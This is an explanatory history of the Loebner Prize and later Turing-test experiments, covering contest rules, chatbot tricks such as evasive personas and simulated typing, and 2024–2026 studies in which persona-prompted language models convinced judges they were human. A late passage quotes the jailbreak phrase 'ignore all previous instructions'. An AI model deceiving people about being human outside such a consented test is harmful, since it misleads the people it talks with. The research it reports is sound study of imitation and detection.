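The committee needed a winner even if no program fooled anybody, and verdicts of "human" or "machine" might not produce one, so it asked each judge to rank all eight terminals from least to most human-like. The program with the best average rank won the $1,500 prize.

Each judge then drew a line through the ranking to separate the terminals they thought were machines from those they thought were human. The line had no effect on the prize, but it produced 80 verdicts, one from each of the ten judges on each of the eight terminals.

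The organisers had told the judges that there were at least two humans and at least two programs, but after the equipment failure there were exactly two humans. A judge who followed the instructions had to put at least two terminals on the human side, so if she called a real person a machine, she also had to call a machine a person. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the mistakes. Epstein agreed that it could have forced an error in two cases, and revealed that two judges had ignored the instructions and drawn the line after a single terminal.

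#### The results

Both humans had better average ranks than any program. Joseph Weintraub's whimsical conversation program, which used much the same tricks as ELIZA, ranked first among the programs, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. The program about relationships, by PARRY's author Kenneth Colby, fooled two judges, and the one imitating a seven-year-old fooled one. The other three programs fooled nobody. In all, judges took a program for a human in eight of 60 verdicts, or 13 percent.

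Some judges also mistook Clay for a computer. Shieber counts three, at least one of whom did so because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare." Epstein says that two judges mistook a comparator for a computer, and Seibel also gives two for Clay. Two has better support, but nobody seems to have settled the matter. Either way, judges were right in about 87 percent of the 80 verdicts (69 or 70).

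That is less impressive than it sounds, because six of the eight terminals were machines, and a judge who wrote "machine" for every one would have been right 75 percent of the time. It is more useful to compare Weintraub's program with Clay. Five of the ten judges thought the program was human, and seven or eight thought Clay was, which is a small gap for a program with so little ability. The result is also weak evidence of what a more determined judge would have found, since there were only ten judges, a seven-minute limit and a ban on awkward questions.

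### From one topic to any topic

Weintraub won again in December 1992, against two other programs, with "men vs. women" as his topic. The 1993 contest still had one topic per terminal, but the conversations were longer. Education Week (1994) reports that each judge had one ten-minute and one eight-minute conversation with each of eight terminals, while referees walked around checking that everyone kept to the subject. Five humans and three programs took part. Weintraub won for the third time, with "liberal or conservative" as his topic. According to Education Week's *Answers* (1994), judges mistook two of the humans, whose topics were abortion and martial arts, for programs.

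By then Loebner and his committee were falling out. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) says that Dennett and other members proposed changes to the contest and resigned after Loebner refused.

*How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) describes the 1995 contest as the first unrestricted one, in which judges could raise any subject and ask trick questions. Weintraub won that too. In a letter to Salon, Loebner (2003) called the old restriction a "horrible rule" and asked how his contest now differed from the test Turing had described.

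One difference was that the details kept changing, as the table shows.

| Contest | Conversation | What the judges did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One topic per terminal, no trickery, about 7 minutes | Ranked eight terminals and drew a line between machines and humans |
| 1993 | One topic per terminal, 10 minutes and then 8 | Decided whether each of eight terminals was a person or a program |
| 2000 | Any topic, about 15 minutes | Ranked ten terminals and rated their "responsiveness" and "human quality" |
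| 2008 | Any topic, 5 minutes | Questioned a program and a human at once and chose between them |
| 2014 | Any topic, 25 minutes | Questioned a program and a human at once and chose between them |
| 2019 | Open to visitors at a four-day exhibition | Voted on programs, with no human comparators |

The time limit went up and down over the years. It was longer in 1993 than in 2000, and it fell to five minutes in 2008 before rising to 25. Fooling a judge in 2008 was therefore much easier than in 2014, even if both results are recorded the same way.

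### Bronze, silver and gold

By 2001 the prize had three levels. de Aenlle (2001), in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, sets out the conditions.

- The bronze medal, with $2,000, went each year to the program that the judges found most human. (The sum varied, and was $4,000 in 2011.)
- The silver medal, with $25,000, was for a program that could fool half the judges in a typed conversation.
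- The gold medal, with $100,000, was for a program that could do so while also responding to speech and images.

Loebner evidently made the $100,000 top prize harder to win later by requiring speech and vision. Discover (1992) describes the money as the reward for an unrestricted test and mentions no such condition, so De Aenlle appears to be wrong that Loebner required both from the start.

Nobody ever won the silver or gold medal. De Aenlle reported in 2001 that both were still unclaimed, and Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* reported the same after the 2008 contest. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) records that the silver medal "was not awarded" that year. In September 2019, the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* explained that a program had to fool at least half the judges, and added, "That has never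 happened." That statement covers every contest up to 2018. The 2019 contest had no human comparators, so no program could have met that condition.

Weintraub's program fooled exactly half the judges in 1991, but this was under the restricted rules and before the silver medal existed.

### Judging in pairs

In 1991 each judge questioned one hidden partner at a time, as in Turing's 1952 version of the test. By 2008 the contest had moved to the three-party format. That year a program called Elbot fooled three of the 12 judges, or 25 percent, while the silver medal would have required six. The figure of 30 percent comes from Turing's prediction, not his criterion, but TechNewsWorld treated it as the pass mark for the Turing test and wrote that Elbot had come very close.

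Twelve games are too few to estimate Elbot's true win rate precisely. If the judges had all tossed coins, there would have been about a 7 percent chance that three or fewer picked Elbot as the human, so its score was not significantly below chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. Loebner's rule did not count such a result as a pass, because it required a fixed score.

Later panels were even smaller. The 2011 contest in Exeter, which the university documented in unusual detail, had four judges, four human comparators and four programs. In each of four rounds, every judge questioned a new pair, one human and one program, and then said which was the computer. Each judge questioned all four programs, and the judges identified the program correctly in all 16 pairings.

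No program won the silver medal, even though small panels made it easier to win by chance. With four judges, a program needed to fool only two to reach the silver standard. A program with a 25 percent chance of fooling each judge would reach that standard about one time in four, compared with about one time in 20 with a panel of 12.

No program had fooled anyone, so the annual prize went to the one the judges ranked most human-like. Bruce Wilcox's Rosette won with a mean rank of 1.5, ahead of Zoe (2.25), ChipVivant (3) and Tutor (3.25). That afternoon four schoolboys questioned the same programs in ten-minute rounds, and also spotted the machine every time. But they put Tutor and Zoe joint first with a mean rank of 2, and Rosette last with 3.25. This suggests that the rankings depended heavily on who was judging, though four judges are very few and the boys had less time than the adults.

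#### Choosing the finalists

The judges in Exeter saw only four of the 13 programs entered. The organisers had put the same 20 questions to each entry, among them "Which is larger, an ant or an anteater?" and "What would I do with a screwdriver?" Some questions tested memory. For example, the questioner mentioned that a friend called Chris liked football, and later asked which friend liked football. The organisers gave one point for a correct, human-like answer and half a point for a partly correct one, then removed the four lowest-scoring entries. Twelve staff and students then voted for the most human-like answers from the remaining nine.

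This first stage was closer to an examination than to an imitation game, because an evasion that might have kept a judge talking could score nothing. In *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018), a program called Aidan got two points for "nice to meet you". When the questioner asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, it replied "really, tell me more" and got zero.

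Some entrants disliked this arrangement. Robby Garner, who won in 1998 and 1999, argued in an online discussion that the 20 questions and the use of experts and journalists as judges had ruined the later contests. He thought Turing had wanted ordinary people to decide. By his own account, his program Albert had fooled two judges in 1998 and one in 1999.

The comparators could also make a judge's task harder without meaning to help the machines. At the Science Museum in London in 2001, a human comparator replied "I need oil" when a judge said they were making mistakes and asked if they were feeling all right.

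### Hosts and winners

The contest moved often. Salon counted nine locations in its first 11 years, including the billiard room of a private club in New York. The Science Museum agreed to host it for 44 years but withdrew after one. Loebner held the contest in his apartment for two years. Readers of Stern's *It's That Time of Year Again* (2005) reported that the 2005 winner there was George, a character of Rollo Carpenter's program Jabberwacky. Several British universities later hosted the contest. From 2014 it belonged to the AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence research, which held it at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker during the war.

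Four people won 16 of the 29 contests. Weintraub won four of the first five. Richard Wallace won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 with ALICE, and Wilcox won four times between 2010 and 2015. Steve Worswick, a designer from Leeds, won five times with Mitsuku, in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019.

The prize's web page wrongly credits Worswick with winning the 2015 contest as well. Wilcox's program Rose was named the most human that year, according to Bletchley Park's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2015). Cellan-Jones, a BBC journalist who served as a judge, found the programs easy to identify. They soon failed to follow the conversation when he talked about keeping slugs off his vegetables and about his dog, Cabbage.

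Almost all the winners were hobbyists or small companies. The BBC reports that somebody unofficially entered Apple's assistant Siri in 2013 and that it finished 14th. Apple had built Siri to carry out requests, not to pass for a person, so the ranking is a poor measure of Siri's abilities.

### The end of the contest

Loebner died in December 2016, and his funding ended. The AISB ran the contest in its usual form for two more years, but few people came to watch at Bletchley Park except passing visitors to the museum. *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* describes the traditional contest as "unsustainable" because it needed sponsors and could not attract them without an audience. It also mentions complaints about the rules and a wish for something livelier than "a recurring meeting of the same few entrants and technologies".

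In September 2019 the AISB made the prize part of a public exhibition at Swansea University. The exhibition showed 17 conversational systems and drew more than 300 visitors (AISB, 2019). Specialised programs could take part alongside those designed for general conversation. Mitsuku won the awards for the most human-like program and the best overall. The visitors knew they were talking to machines, so the last Loebner Prize compared the chatbots' popularity and no longer tested whether they could pass for humans.

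The Loebner Prize was not held again after 2019, and in November 2020 the BBC's *Robot Bores* called it "now defunct". By then Mitsuku, renamed Kuki, was competing online against BlenderBot, a program from Facebook's AI division. Worswick had written Kuki's rules by hand over 15 years. The two programs talked to each other around the clock for two weeks while the public voted on which was more human-like. When the BBC reported on the contest, Kuki had received 79 percent of about 15,000 votes.

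## How programs won the contests, and the dispute over the prize

The early winners of the Loebner Prize understood little more of a conversation than ELIZA had. Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, read the transcripts of all the earlier contests before he entered in 1996. He noticed that the contestants had each found a way to limit what a judge could talk about. One had made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions.

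### Repeating the judge's words

Joseph Weintraub's program relied heavily on ELIZA's pronoun-swapping. In 1991 a judge remarked on the unpleasant weather, said they were ready for some fun and asked for a joke. The program replied with a stock line about the weather, then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun".

The trick fails on slightly awkward grammar. When the same judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", the program swapped every pronoun, including the last one, and asked what made the judge think "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i".

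At the press conference, Shieber, who was a referee that day, asked Weintraub how he would expose his own winning program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it verbatim later. Shieber pointed out that the rule against trickery forbade judges to do this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rule also forbade.

### Characters with a built-in excuse

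PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient, was more elaborate than ELIZA. Colby wanted to test a theory of paranoia by building a program that followed it. PARRY kept track of the interview and of a simulated state of mind, so it replied angrily if an interviewer provoked it. It also brought up new subjects. In one interview that Hutchens reproduces, it says people get on its nerves, asks whether the doctor knows anything about bookies, and starts a story about one who didn't pay.

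Colby thought Turing's man-and-woman game made a poor experiment because nobody is an expert judge of womanliness, whereas psychiatrists are expert judges of paranoia. According to History of Information's *Kenneth Colby Develops PARRY*, experienced psychiatrists used teleprinters to interview a mixture of real patients and computers running PARRY, and a second group of 33 psychiatrists also took part in the test. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of such interviews did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, reported that computer scientists couldn't tell them apart either.

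A group of 33 judges could easily score near 50 percent even if psychiatrists in general would be right 60 percent of the time. But the choice to imitate a paranoid patient matters more than the small number of judges. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or give an unrelated answer, so PARRY seemed more like a patient when it failed to understand an interviewer.

Joseph Weizenbaum made fun of this in a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. He announced a model of infantile autism that "responds exactly as does an autistic patient - that is, not at all", and added that it ran on a plain typewriter with no computer attached. (Shieber cited Weizenbaum's letter in a 1994 article but credited the joke to John McCarthy in a blog post twenty years later.) The joke depends on a crude idea of autism, but its logic is sound. If the people being imitated don't answer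 questions, a machine that can't answer them will pass. The joke is also a little unfair to Colby, who was trying to validate a model of paranoia and had built a program that did much more than a typewriter, though his test couldn't show how much more.

Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thinks it explains Weintraub's victory in 1991. Weintraub had declared "whimsical conversation" as his topic, but whimsy is a style, not a topic. Nonsense counted as failure in a program that discussed burgundy wines, but as whimsy in Weintraub's. A judge could hardly catch his program in a mistake, and occasionally it produced, by chance, a remark that seemed inspired. Shieber thought Weintraub "heartily deserved to win" for finding the loophole. The program that played a seven-year-old used the same strategy, since few people would hold ignorance against a child.

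### Steering and stored replies

Thomas Whalen won in 1994 with a program that played a cleaner. The cleaner was barely literate and worked nights, and so didn't read books or newspapers or watch prime-time television. The cleaner was also afraid of being fired over a radio stolen from a laboratory. Whalen hoped judges would ask about the radio, because he had already written answers to those questions.

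In the 1995 contest this worked for a few lines at a time. The cleaner told a judge that his boss made him feel sick in his stomach. The judge asked, "are you taking pepto?" (a stomach medicine), and the program replied, "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life." Presumably the word "taking" had triggered a denial of theft. The cleaner then called the judge an asshole and, when asked to explain, said only "Huh?" and "Beats me". When asked where he worked, he gave a coherent answer again, naming the building.

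Whalen came second to Weintraub that year. According to Hutchens, Whalen concluded that the judges preferred their own topics to any that a program offered, and that they disliked "I don't know" but tolerated replies that had nothing to do with the question. He believed he had lost because he refused to use such replies, which Weintraub's program produced constantly.

A program that relies on stored replies needs many of them, because judges notice repetition. Michael Mauldin entered the first three contests with a program he had developed over four years. *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes how this work depended on constant contact with people in TinyMUDs, text-based virtual worlds that many users shared over the internet. His character there, Julia, had several answers to the same question. When one user kept asking who Fuzzy was, Julia replied that he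 was a guy she had met in a bar, then her Amway representative, and later the world's third greatest hacker.

Richard Wallace's ALICE took this much further. It had more than 40,000 categories, compared with about 200 for ELIZA, according to the A.L.I.C.E. Artificial Intelligence Foundation's *History of Alice*. A category pairs a pattern that a user might type with the reply to give, and Wallace used the web to get samples of what people really typed. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), ALICE had no representation of knowledge, did no reasoning and didn't remember what the user had said from one exchange to the next. This didn't embarrass Wallace, who thought that people mostly repeat canned answers too. Steve Worswick wrote Mitsuku in AIML, the language Wallace designed for ALICE.

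Some techniques imitated the way people type. In the early contests the judges saw each message appear as the other party typed it, so programmers added typing errors, pauses for thought and a human typing speed. Hutchens objected that this violated Turing's idea that judges should tell the candidates apart by language alone. But a teleprinter would also have shown the letters one by one, and Turing had allowed such tricks.

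### Winning in a month

Hutchens combined most of these techniques in a program called HeX. He gave himself only February 1996 to design, write and test it, because he wanted to show that the contest was futile. He reasoned that if a month's work could beat programs that others had been improving for years, the contest's structure was flawed.

Hutchens learned from the transcripts what to prepare for. Most of the judges' questions began with words like "what" or "where", and nearly all ended with a question mark, so they were easy to recognise. Word-for-word repetition was the clearest sign of a program, and longer replies seemed more human than short ones. A human comparator rated the most human participant in 1994 attributed his success to being irritable and openly rude to the judges, so Hutchens gave HeX a personality, modelled on his own.

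HeX tried a series of methods in order until one of them produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords and used a prepared answer, provided it had not already given that answer.
2. It checked for common ways of tricking a program, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It called MegaHAL, another of Hutchens's programs, which generated sentences at random, and used the result if it contained at least two keywords.
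4. It turned the judge's sentence into an evasion. "What is a glooble?" would become "I don't know what a glooble is", and HeX had hundreds of templates for varying such replies.
5. If all this failed, it accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar.

HeX won the 1996 contest. The win is good evidence for what Hutchens wanted to show, since he had announced in advance what a win would mean. Winning was less impressive than it sounds, because he could learn from the transcripts of five earlier contests and one of the entries had to win.

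### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The technique of giving a program a character whose mistakes judges would excuse had its greatest success outside the Loebner Prize. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, where the program Eugene Goostman played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a foreign language. After five-minute chats, about a third of the judges took it for a human. The organiser, cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, declared that "Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time on Saturday". Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) complained that reporters had uncritically repeated this claim and the press release's description of a chatbot as a supercomputer.

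The announcement treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, the same mistake that TechNewsWorld had made about Elbot in 2008. Shieber objects in the blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that the judges identified the program correctly almost 70 percent of the time, whereas a real pass would require them to do no better than chance. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, told Shieber that each five-minute session covered two simultaneous chats and that the system often responded slowly. He estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each partner.

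Dividing the five minutes between two partners departs less from Turing than Shieber implies, because the judge in Turing's forecast also questions two parties. Goostman seems to have roughly fulfilled the forecast, 14 years late, but that isn't much of an achievement. Shieber thinks one could argue that ELIZA had already fulfilled it in the 1960s, though nobody ran the experiment.

Slightly more demanding questions exposed Goostman. Aaronson, a computer scientist, published his chat with the program in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said that it couldn't make a choice right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and later gave an identical answer for an ant. Aaronson knew that he was talking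 to a program and was trying to embarrass it, so his chat doesn't show how many ordinary judges would have noticed. However, his questions required no expertise, and even a 13-year-old with poor English would know that a mountain is bigger than a shoebox.

### Bigger springs

In his 1994 article on the first Loebner contest, Shieber argued that such events could not advance the field. He thought a technology prize works only if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what people can already do.

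His model is the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight. Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, established it in 1959 and initially offered £5,000 for flying a half-mile figure-eight course. Nobody was seriously trying to build such an aircraft at the time, so the purpose of the prize was to get people to start. The task was within reach because scientists already understood the aerodynamics, materials and physiology involved. Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*, and by then several other teams were flying substantial distances. A prize offered too early does not get people started in this way. In about 1912, when a flight of one metre at a height of ten centimetres could win an award, a Paris newspaper offered a prize, never won, for flying to Versailles and back under human power.

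Shieber thought the Loebner Prize failed both conditions. Its stated purpose, on the application form, was to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", but the contest wasn't a controlled experiment and had mostly produced publicity. Newspapers reported that a computer had fooled half of a human panel. Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test" until Daniel Dennett, on behalf of the prize committee, threatened to sue. Robert Epstein, who had organised the contest, concluded from it that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years".

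To show what was wrong with that conclusion, Shieber imagines a da Vinci Prize, founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so the sensible way to win the next contest is to build bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress, because everyone is still making springs. Meanwhile Leonardo has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. This work will matter in the long run, but the contest can't measure it because it doesn't yet get anyone higher off the ground.

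The committee had tried to make the task feasible by giving each terminal a single topic. Shieber replies that this limits the domain but leaves the task as hard as before. Finance is a domain, while withdrawing money from a bank account is a task, and a machine can handle the withdrawal without being able to hold a conversation about finance. Charles Babbage would have found it no easier to design a calculating machine that multiplied only even numbers. A conversation about Washington can likewise require almost anything that an unrestricted conversation does. Language researchers already used properly limited tasks, such as answering database queries or transcribing speech, and could score them without relying on a judge's impressions.

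But Shieber didn't think a prize for a limited task would solve the problem. At the Message Understanding Conferences, where research systems competed on such tasks, entrants had been moving towards keyword-spotting and similar shortcuts because these scored better in the short term. He concluded that behavioural tests are "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals", and proposed that Loebner's money go to an award like a Nobel Prize. Technical researchers would check and nominate particular discoveries from any field, and a committee of eminent thinkers would choose among them, giving the award only when a discovery deserved it.

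### Loebner, Dennett and Minsky

Loebner replied in the same issue of the journal. He suspected Shieber of wanting to tell him how to spend his money and, Salon reports, said he looked forward "with great anticipation to The Shieber Prize". He wrote in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never formally tried. That claim overlooks Colby's experiment with PARRY, although the experiment was not an open contest.

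Loebner's first answer to the argument about springs was that contestants would have time for long-term work because the prize was offered every year. This somewhat misses the point, since an inventor may well work on an aerofoil for twenty years while someone with springs wins the prize every year. Loebner also answered that research on springs is useful. Mozart complained that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, and coaches might have become comfortable sooner if people had tried hard to fly with springs. Research often does have unexpected uses, and Hutchens, though he thought the contest doomed, conceded that it might lead to better ways of querying databases in ordinary language.

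Still, later events support Shieber. Language models, which now do far better in imitation tests than any Loebner winner did, came out of research on predicting text, in which the contest played little part. MegaHAL, which Hutchens also entered in 1996, used a primitive form of text prediction. It chose each word according to what had followed the previous two words in its training text, a method that goes back to Claude Shannon in the 1940s. It produced mostly nonsense, and Hutchens was sure it would come last. An annual contest could not show that this approach was more promising than prepared jokes.

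Dennett defended the contest on different grounds, telling Shieber that it would teach us little about AI for a long time, but "some non-negligible things about social psychology". Shieber answered that a large literature already covered how people behave when they communicate by computer, and that nobody had designed the contest to add to it. Both have a point. Whalen's observation that judges forgive an irrelevant answer sooner than an admission of ignorance is the sort of thing Dennett meant, but it rests on a programmer's impressions of a few judges. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2008), Dennett called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test, but still credited it with producing unexpected observations.

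By then Dennett had long given up on the contest. He thought winning it took "too much Disney and not enough science". He and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow had proposed a preliminary round, similar to the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to trace. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or handle arguments with an unstated premise, and only those that did well would go on to entertain the judges. Loebner rejected the idea and Dennett resigned. Salon's writer suspected that the proposal was meant to get rid of the hobbyists. Dennett didn't deny that it would exclude most of them, but his reason was that no serious laboratory would enter a contest in which a simple trick could beat real language comprehension. He compared it to entering a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain when the first car over the cliff wins.

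In a 2001 email, Loebner wrote that he added the requirement to handle sound and images after the committee had resigned. He believed that Turing had intended a more general test than people realised, and he would have liked to require robotics as well. Hutchens thought the new requirement removed the main incentive to enter, because no program was close to meeting it.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, wanted the contest to stop. In 1995 he noticed a clause in the rules under which Loebner might revoke the prize if somebody used the term "Loebner Competition" without permission. Minsky posted a message to two internet newsgroups, hoping that someone would do so and "spare us the horror of this obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". He offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to revoke the prize. Loebner reasoned that the contest would end only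 when a program won the gold medal, so Minsky would be honour-bound to pay that program's author $100. He issued a press release naming Minsky as a co-sponsor.

### Faults of the rules and faults of imitation

Many of these complaints are about how Loebner ran his contest. An organiser can drop the ban on trickery, allow more time and choose judges who know what to ask. Hutchens says the programs did considerably worse in the unrestricted contest of 1995, where most of the judges were computer journalists. Weintraub could still win that year because Loebner had chosen to guarantee an annual prize. Short conversations and undemanding judges also contributed a good deal to Goostman's success.

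Other faults would remain under any rules. Hayes and Ford complained of one of them, that a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. Shieber's objection that the task was too hard also applied to every unrestricted imitation test of the time, however well organised, but only while no machine came close to passing.

Characters that excuse poor answers are harder to classify. Choosing similar human comparators, such as real Ukrainian boys for Goostman, might expose a program's lack of basic knowledge, but it would not always be enough. Colby compared PARRY with real paranoid patients, and it passed because the patients were evasive too. To rule out such characters, the rules would have to require the machine to imitate a cooperative adult who tries to answer the question. The judge would then have to decide whether each answer was any good, as well as whether a person had written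 it.

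## Language models in imitation tests, 2024 to 2026

Eugene Goostman's programmers had to prepare the boy's replies in advance. A language model generates its own replies, so an experimenter only has to write a persona prompt, which instructs the model to play a certain kind of person.

Results depend heavily on these instructions. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tried many prompts in an online two-party test, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 6 percent of games with one prompt and in 35 percent with another. They took ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for a human in 22 percent of games, more often than GPT-4 with the first prompt.

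The best prompt eventually reached about 50 percent. Jones and Bergen (2024) adapted it for a controlled experiment with 500 participants, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Each judge had one five-minute conversation. The judges said "human" in 54 percent of the games against GPT-4, 50 percent against the older GPT-3.5 and 22 percent against ELIZA. In the version that Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published, a later model, GPT-4o, reached 77 percent.

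The paper's title slightly overstates GPT-4's performance. Judges said "human" in 67 percent of games with a real person and 54 percent of games with GPT-4, a statistically significant difference. They could therefore tell people from GPT-4, though not well. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right between 56 and 57 percent of the time.

Early three-party tests went much worse for the machines. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Restrepo Echavarría, in which ChatGPT-4 played ten seven-minute games. The judges identified it in nine, and said they recognised it because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. Temtsin and colleagues ran their own test of GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit and with Turing's man-and-woman game as a baseline. Only one judge in 37 mistook the model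 for the human.

### Why a second partner makes the test harder

A judge with a single partner has to compare its replies with her own idea of how people type. If she talks to a person and a machine at the same time, she can ask both the same question and compare their answers. She also can't call both of them human or both of them machines.

A standard model from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory, suggests how much this should matter. Suppose that each partner leaves the judge with an impression of humanness, and that these impressions vary from game to game along a bell curve. In a two-party test she says "human" whenever the impression is strong enough. Rates of 67 percent for people and 54 percent for GPT-4 then put the average person 0.34 standard deviations above the average GPT-4. A judge who sees both at once picks the partner who makes the stronger impression,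 and is right with a probability of

Φ(0.34 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.59,

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. GPT-4's win rate in a three-party test would therefore be about 40 percent. The same calculation gives ELIZA about 20 percent, which is close to the 23 percent it later scored in real three-party games.

If this is roughly right, adding a second partner would lower GPT-4's score by about 14 percentage points, far too little to explain why judges caught such models in more than 90 percent of the early three-party games. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments, such as the models' instructions, the time available and the participants.

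### The three-party experiment of Jones and Bergen

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the persona prompt in the three-party format. They preregistered the experiment: they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

They ran it first with 126 psychology students at their own university, who received course credit, and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 21 for the students and 39 for the Prolific participants. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human comparator, so judges compared the machines with people from their own group.

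The judge had a split screen with one conversation on each side. She sent the first message to each partner, after which everybody could send only one message at a time, of at most 300 characters. After five minutes, or earlier if she wished, she chose the partner she thought was human, rated her confidence and gave a reason. The machines paused before replying, longer for longer messages, so that their speed would not reveal them. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The typical conversation had eight messages, or about four exchanges with each partner, much the same as Luke Hunsberger's estimate for the judges who met Goostman.

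Jones and Bergen tested two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also gave the model information that a human in its place would have, such as the game's instructions, recent news and, for games with students, the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this character and these two models after a pilot study with five prompts and seven models.

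ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they could not tell even ELIZA from a person, a language model's 50 percent win rate might mean only that they were not paying attention. GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, was a second point of comparison.

The table gives the win rates in percent, including those from a later experiment with 15-minute games.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
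|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona prompt | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

The judges identified ELIZA far more often than expected by chance, so most of them were evidently trying. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, so its success does not rest on a failure to find a difference between it and humans. It would also meet Turing's criterion, unless men pretending to be women fool judges in more than 73 percent of games.

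The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. It won 45 percent of its 108 games with the students, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 36 to 55 percent. Jones and Bergen also say that the online workers could not distinguish either model from humans when it had the basic prompt. But GPT-4.5's 42 percent win rate there comes from only 76 games, and a larger sample might well have shown that these judges could tell the difference.

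The students were better judges than the online workers, whatever kinds of question they asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with their human partners and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in more than two thirds of the games.

#### Fifteen minutes instead of five

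Because five minutes is a short time to split between two partners, Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment, with 205 online workers and 396 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The typical conversation now had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, which is only just significantly more than half, and LLaMa won 56 percent.

Temtsin and colleagues object that the models won by a narrower margin in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute ones, and ask whether a longer test, or one with no limit, would reverse the result. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 can't answer this, because they are different models. LLaMa played in both experiments, and its win rate among online workers fell from 65 to 56 percent. A drop of that size would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the extra time made no difference. However, judges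 in the five-minute experiments also did better against LLaMa in the games that lasted longer. In the 15-minute experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. The evidence is consistent with a modest advantage from extra time, but it doesn't show whether that advantage would keep growing over an hour.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude from their experiment that it is premature to say that language models have passed the Turing test. Their method follows Turing's paper more closely, and they controlled the surroundings, which nobody can do online. But their conclusion is too broad, since they tested only one older model. In the San Diego experiment, GPT-4o with the basic prompt also lost about four games in five to real people, so both experiments show that a capable model can fail badly.

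### What the judges asked and what they noticed

Turing imagined a judge who asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Most of the judges in San Diego and online made conversation. In 61 percent of the games they made small talk, asking what the partner did for a living or had done that day. In half of them they asked about opinions, feelings and experiences or tried out the partner's sense of humour. They asked outright whether the partner was human in 19 percent. Only 12 percent of the games included any question that tested knowledge or reasoning. (A game could fall into several of these categories.)

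The judges did best when they typed something odd, such as a string of random letters, or tried a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Joseph Weintraub had recommended using gibberish against his own program in 1991.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen explain that models' training text is full of people describing what it's like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces. In their 2024 experiment, by contrast, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 percent of the time. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but questions that expose current models may not work on later ones.

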